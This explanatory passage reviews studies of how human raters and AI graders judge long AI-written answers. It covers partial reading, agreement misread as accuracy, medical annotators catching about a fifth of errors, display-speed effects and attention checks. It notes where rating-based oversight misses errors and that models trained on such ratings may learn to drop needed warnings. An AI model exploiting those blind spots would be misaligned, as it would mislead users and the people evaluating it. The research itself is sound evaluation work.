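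A short wait might have too small an effect to detect. For the rater described earlier, who has one paragraph of B left, a 30-second wait between pairs raises the longest worthwhile reading time only from six seconds to eight. The paragraph takes 15 seconds to read, so reading it would be worthwhile only if the wait were longer than two and a quarter minutes.

A wait also lets raters rest, so tired raters might read further after one even if they were not foraging. To rule this out, the researchers could announce the length of the wait at the start and look only at the first pair, when nobody has rested yet but raters who forage already have a reason to read further.

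The result would also depend on what raters want. Raters who only want to finish gain nothing from reading further, however long the wait. If the wait had no effect, it could be because raters don't weigh the next pair against the current one or because they don't care about being right. The experimenters could distinguish these explanations by paying half of the raters for correct verdicts. If a longer wait made only those raters read further, that would be good evidence that they were foraging for accuracy and the others were not.

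## What unread passages do to ratings, and what changes reading

Even if raters stop early, the text they skip might make little difference to their ratings. The main evidence is that in PreferRead, coverage was almost the same for raters who agreed with each other as for those who disagreed (58 and 57 per cent).

This is weak reassurance, because the same coverage can result from an unread ending or from scattered skipped words. People may also read more of difficult pairs, which are the ones they disagree about, and this would hide any benefit of reading further. The bigger problem is that the comparison uses agreement to measure quality.

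### Why agreement is not accuracy

In the earlier example, where answer A has a dangerous ending, 80 per cent of raters who read everything choose B, while 80 per cent of those who stop halfway choose A. The table shows how agreement changes as more raters stop halfway.

| Raters who stop halfway | Chance that two raters agree | Raters who choose B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 80% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |
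| All | 68% | 20% |

Two raters agree as often when nobody reads the ending as when everybody does, and least often when some read it and others don't. If all the raters were skipping the ending and a developer persuaded half of them to read it, agreement would fall from 68 to 50 per cent, even though the verdicts had improved.

Researchers still rely heavily on agreement. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. About 46 per cent of the papers reported a figure for agreement, but only 6 per cent reported filtering their data using steps such as attention checks. Mei and colleagues do not consider agreement alone enough evidence of a good evaluation.

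### Errors that medical annotators missed

A better test compares ratings with errors that someone else has confirmed. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) did this with chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Their annotators included medical professionals, students training for medical work and AI researchers. Each annotator first rated the accuracy of a whole answer on a three-point scale, then checked each section for errors. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, also checked for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed the sections where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

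The annotators agreed with one another mostly because they missed the same errors. Pairs agreed about 85 per cent of the time on whether a section contained an error, nearly always because both thought it didn't. But when Cecil and Freedman added the medical experts' decisions, they found that individual annotators had caught only 21 per cent of the sections with errors. With the fact-checkers' decisions, the figure was 20 per cent.

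Ratings of whole answers were only loosely related to the errors inside them. The correlation between an answer's average accuracy rating and the share of its sections with errors was −0.39, so each accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the other. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average rating had an error in at least one section. For answers with only one or two sections, all containing errors, the most common rating was still "fully accurate".

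Some of this mismatch is reasonable, because a rater can forgive a trivial slip in a long answer. But the medical experts called the problem major in 35 per cent of their initial judgments.

The true catch rate could be higher than 20 per cent, because the reviewers saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and sometimes counted problems, such as missing information, that the annotators' instructions did not cover. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves. Two medical experts who judged the same section agreed 81 per cent of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67 per cent of the time. But most errors that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 flagged never reached the reviewers, which makes the catch rate look too high.

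### Not reading, not noticing and not reporting

Cecil and Freedman did not record what anyone read, so their data can't distinguish errors that annotators never read from errors they read but didn't notice. A catch rate of 21 per cent could mean that annotators read everything and recognised 21 per cent of the errors. It could also mean that they read 35 per cent of the sections with errors and recognised 60 per cent of the errors in them. Making annotators read everything would nearly triple the catch rate in the second case but would not change it in the first.

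The annotators had to give a verdict on every section, so they probably missed more errors by not noticing them than by not reading the text. But someone can mark a section as correct after a glance, and even a careful reader can miss an error without the relevant knowledge. The medical experts themselves said in 12 per cent of their judgments that they needed to do more research.

Checking can take more effort than reading. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 21 people assessed AI-written advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Six people spotted advice that broke a stated requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a source. In the main study, the requirements stayed on screen beside the answer, while readers had to click to open the sources. If the pilot used the same interface, part of the difference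 may come from the effort of reaching the sources, which is travel in foraging terms, though the numbers are very small.

People also notice errors without acting on them. In their main experiment, with 180 people, Zheng and colleagues planted a broken requirement in two of the three answers each person saw. Afterwards they explained each mistake and asked whether the person had noticed it. When people said they had, they had mentioned the mistake in their written requests for changes only 72 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases they had not even selected the faulty paragraph. Hindsight may have led some people to say they had noticed a mistake when they hadn't, but a rating can still leave out a problem that the rater saw.

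### The same text shown in two ways

The way an answer appears on screen can change how people judge it, even when the words are the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a natural experiment on Compar:IA, the French comparison site. To save money, the site had started storing answers to opening prompts. When someone sent a prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between showing the stored answer and generating a new one from the same model.

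New answers appeared on screen gradually, as the model wrote them. The site's developers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but the program cut the pauses short. The median stored answer took about 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median new answer.

Chen and colleagues had votes on 265 texts that were shown both gradually and all at once. Excluding ties, the same text won 57 per cent of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared at once. The result was similar when the choice between new and stored answers was random: stored answers were about 26 percentage points less likely to win. Voters were also less likely to call the same text complete when it appeared at once, and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect. These labels may show how people justified their votes rather than what they believed about any particular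 claim.

One explanation is that people value effort they can see. In earlier experiments with travel and dating websites, people valued a service more if they could watch it working, even when the results were identical. An answer that appears at once may look as if less work went into it. The other explanation is that text that appears gradually may hold people's attention and be easier to follow, whereas a sudden block of text encourages skimming. Readers also can't skip to a paragraph that isn't on the screen yet.

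Both easier reading and visible effort predict that the stored version will lose. Chen and colleagues had data on votes, comments and later actions, but not on reading, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. If easier reading is the right one, the experiment shows partial reading changing votes on a large scale, but if the cause is visible effort, people could have read both versions equally well.

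Both also predict that extra time makes no difference once an answer has begun. The results roughly agree, since answers that took longer than usual for their length gained no detectable advantage. This casts some doubt on Scale AI's suggestion that people take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought.

Comparing answers by length did not settle the question, though it could have helped, because people can read a very short answer at a glance however it appears. The penalty for appearing at once was about 19 percentage points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500. But the estimate for short answers is so uncertain that the true penalty could be close to zero or nearly 40 points, and a separate test found no clear trend with length.

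Chen and colleagues propose telling half the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. This should weaken the effect if visible effort causes it. Recording which words people read would test the reading explanation more directly. The result may also differ for long or unusual questions, because the site could reuse answers only to repeated prompts, and many of those were as simple as asking for the capital of France.

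### Slow replies and the next question

On Compar:IA, each doubling of the wait for the first pair of answers lowered the chance that someone asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23 per cent. This effect did not appear in the votes, because a vote only compares one answer with the other and can't show that both were slow.

After a slow first reply, a person expects to wait longer for the next answer, which counts as travel time in foraging theory. A follow-up question is then less likely to be worth the time compared with whatever else the person could be doing, so the theory predicts fewer follow-up questions.

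The theory also predicts that people will read more of the answer they already have as travel time increases. In the earlier worked example, raising the travel time from 10 seconds to 20 raises the best reading time from 32 seconds to 43. Chen and colleagues analysed more than four million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. When a reply took nearly three times as long as usual, people who continued the conversation took about 19 per cent longer to send their next message. The study didn't measure reading time, so they may have been reading more carefully or may have turned to something else during the wait.

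Follow-up questions did not fall as steadily with slower replies as the theory might suggest. On Compar:IA, nearly all of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where people typically waited about a minute or more. In WildChat, where replies were much faster, most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest. People may also stop because the answer was all they needed, so fewer questions don't necessarily mean they were dissatisfied.

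### Judging an answer piece by piece

The most direct way to change what raters inspect is to choose it for them. If a program highlights one sentence at a time and raters must judge each one, they can't base their rating on the opening alone.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared rating a sample of an answer's sentences with rating the whole answer. Six physicians assessed 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by other physicians and some by AI models. They rated half of the answers they assessed as a whole. For the other half, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, with the rest of the answer still visible.

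When raters judged individual sentences instead of whole answers, their agreement about correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because it is hard to tell whether a sentence is relevant without considering the whole answer. Rating sentences also took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239.

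Higher agreement doesn't prove that the physicians caught more errors, because they judged almost every answer correct when they rated it by sentence. Raters who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. The annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study judged every section and still missed about four fifths of those with errors. Requiring a verdict on each part makes it harder for raters to skip text, but it doesn't give them the knowledge or time to check the claims in it.

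Length seems to affect ratings differently when raters judge whole answers than when they judge individual sentences. Physicians wrote the shortest answers, which scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged them whole but 0.99 when raters judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters of whole answers mistook length for quality. But a rating of a whole answer can also reflect what the answer leaves out, which raters can't see from a single sentence.

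Rating only three sentences per answer gave results close to those for six and took about as long as rating the whole text. This suits a developer who wants to know how accurate a model is on average, since a random sample is as likely to include the last sentence as the first. But it is a poor way to catch a single dangerous sentence, because a random sample of three sentences from an eight-sentence answer will miss it five times out of eight.

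### Asking raters questions

De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of answers. This would change what raters gain from reading, because a passage unlikely to affect the verdict would still help them answer a question. They did not test the idea. The nearest evidence comes from Wilkinson and colleagues' study of texts about the heart, in which students who expected difficult questions spent more of their time on harder texts.

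Raters might also look for the answer instead of reading. If they know the question will be about safety, they can go straight to the heading that mentions it. The questions would need to be unpredictable and appear only after the text is gone. Somebody also has to write them, and raters need to be paid for the extra time. At $15 an hour and 225 words a minute, reading another 400 words costs about 44 cents per rater.

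Some questions make people check answers less. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, half of the participants answered two questions from the AI system about their preferences before seeing each answer, such as whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves. These participants spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 per cent for the others.

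They also accepted more of the sound answers, 76 per cent compared with 61. The gap in acceptance rates between sound and faulty answers was about the same in both groups, at 24 and 22 percentage points. The questions seem to have made people more likely to accept any answer, without making them much worse at telling good from bad.

The effect was stronger when the mistake was on a topic the AI system had asked about. People accepted 60 per cent of these answers, compared with 43 per cent of answers with a mistake elsewhere. One faulty answer followed the person's wish to install the lock themselves but gave a delivery time of two weeks, when the lock had to be in place within one. A person who has just discussed installation may feel the matter is settled. The advice may also be more appealing because it follows their choice. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because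 the questions changed both the conversation and the answers.

In both cases, people have less reason to expect that further reading will change their minds. A question that sends them back to the requirements after they have read the answer might have the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues recommend trying this but did not test it in their experiment.

### Attention checks

An attention check is an item with a known correct response that a developer hides among ordinary tasks to find out who is reading. It can also make people read more if failing carries a penalty. Suppose that skipping a 15-second paragraph saves a rater about 6 cents' worth of time, and that one answer in twenty has a check in that paragraph. A rater who cares only about money will read the paragraph if failing the check costs more than about $1.25.

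Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, offered a bonus to 124 crowd workers who marked errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions by comparing them with longer source texts. Each worker saw two checks among ten items. One check described a Dubai hotel as having views across the Hudson River. Workers earned £8 an hour, plus £4.60 an hour if they passed both checks.

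Only 24 per cent passed. Experts who reviewed a sample of the marked errors found that slightly more than half were not errors. This problem was worse with longer source texts, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact marked it as wrong. Leaving a text early can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors. After spending almost £800, Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgments.

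A worker who fails a check may have read the text but misunderstood what counted as an error. About two thirds of the annotators passed in an earlier study of the same kind of hotel descriptions, which used a simpler task and one check.

Passing an attention check is also limited evidence of careful reading. A skimmer can notice the Hudson River in a description of Dubai and still miss a subtle mistake. Two AI models passed Schmidtová and colleagues' check, but one of them then found very few of the other errors. A check in the first paragraph also doesn't show whether anyone read the last paragraph.

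### Shorter and reordered answers

A rater is more likely to reach the end of a shorter answer. In the earlier ten-paragraph illustration, a rater has a 23 per cent chance of catching an error in the last paragraph. If the answer had five paragraphs, the chance would be 39 per cent. But cutting an answer may remove a warning the user needs, and training a model on ratings of short answers may teach it to leave such warnings out.

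Reordering the paragraphs spreads raters' attention across them without requiring anyone to read more. If each rater saw the ten paragraphs in a different random order, the chance of catching an error would be 39 per cent wherever the author had put it. The table shows the chance that at least one of three raters catches the error.

| Where the author put the error | Same order for every rater | Random order for each rater |
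|---|---|---|
| First paragraph | 94% | 77% |
| Last paragraph | 55% | 77% |

These figures assume that raters stop at the same rate and notice errors equally well in any order. The code review experiment gives some reason to expect a benefit from shuffling, since more people found the unchecked condition when it was in the first file. But a proof or a set of instructions makes no sense with its steps shuffled, and a developer usually wants a rating of the answer that users will see. Shuffling works better for answers made up of independent sections. For other answers, the developer could keep the order and ask each rater to check a different section closely after a first reading.

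### Automated graders

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge answers. Unlike people, these models process every word they receive, but how well they detect errors still depends on where the errors are.

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer and harmless counterparts at the same points in another. They then checked whether two graders scored the sound copy higher or picked it as better.

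GPT-4o did worst when the errors were in the middle, and its accuracy generally fell as the answers got longer. The other grader, a small reward model, detected errors best near the end, and its accuracy changed little with length. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from its training, because the two texts in a training pair start with the same prompt and differ only later.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models checking financial documents. The models were best at finding errors in the last third of a document and worst in the middle. An error's position may matter less for newer graders, but an automated grader can miss an error without stopping early.

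A developer might combine the small reward model with human readers, because the model was strongest near the end, where people tend to read least. In the medical study, GPT-5 found 71 to 80 per cent of the sections with errors, compared with about 20 per cent for individual annotators. This comparison is biased towards GPT-5, because its findings partly determined which sections the experts reviewed. In new runs whose findings the experts had not reviewed, it caught fewer errors but still far more than a typical annotator. It also missed some that people caught.

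Dividing an answer into sentences is less clearly useful for an automated grader than for a person. Bologna and colleagues found that it did not consistently bring GPT-4o's ratings closer to the physicians'. This would make sense if the method helps people partly by making them read, but GPT-4o may instead have lacked some of the physicians' knowledge.

Automated graders can also favour an answer because of where it appears in a pair. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that some graders chose the same position again after researchers swapped the two answers. PreferRead's human raters showed no such bias. Developers can detect this bias by running every comparison in both orders, but that won't reveal errors the grader misses within the answers.

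A reward model may also inherit the blind spots of the people who supplied its training data. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on only the first part of each answer could still assess full answers effectively. People may have mostly judged the openings, or good openings may usually lead to good endings, so that the endings add little even for people who read them. Answers with sound openings and faulty endings would distinguish these explanations, if someone had checked the endings independently.
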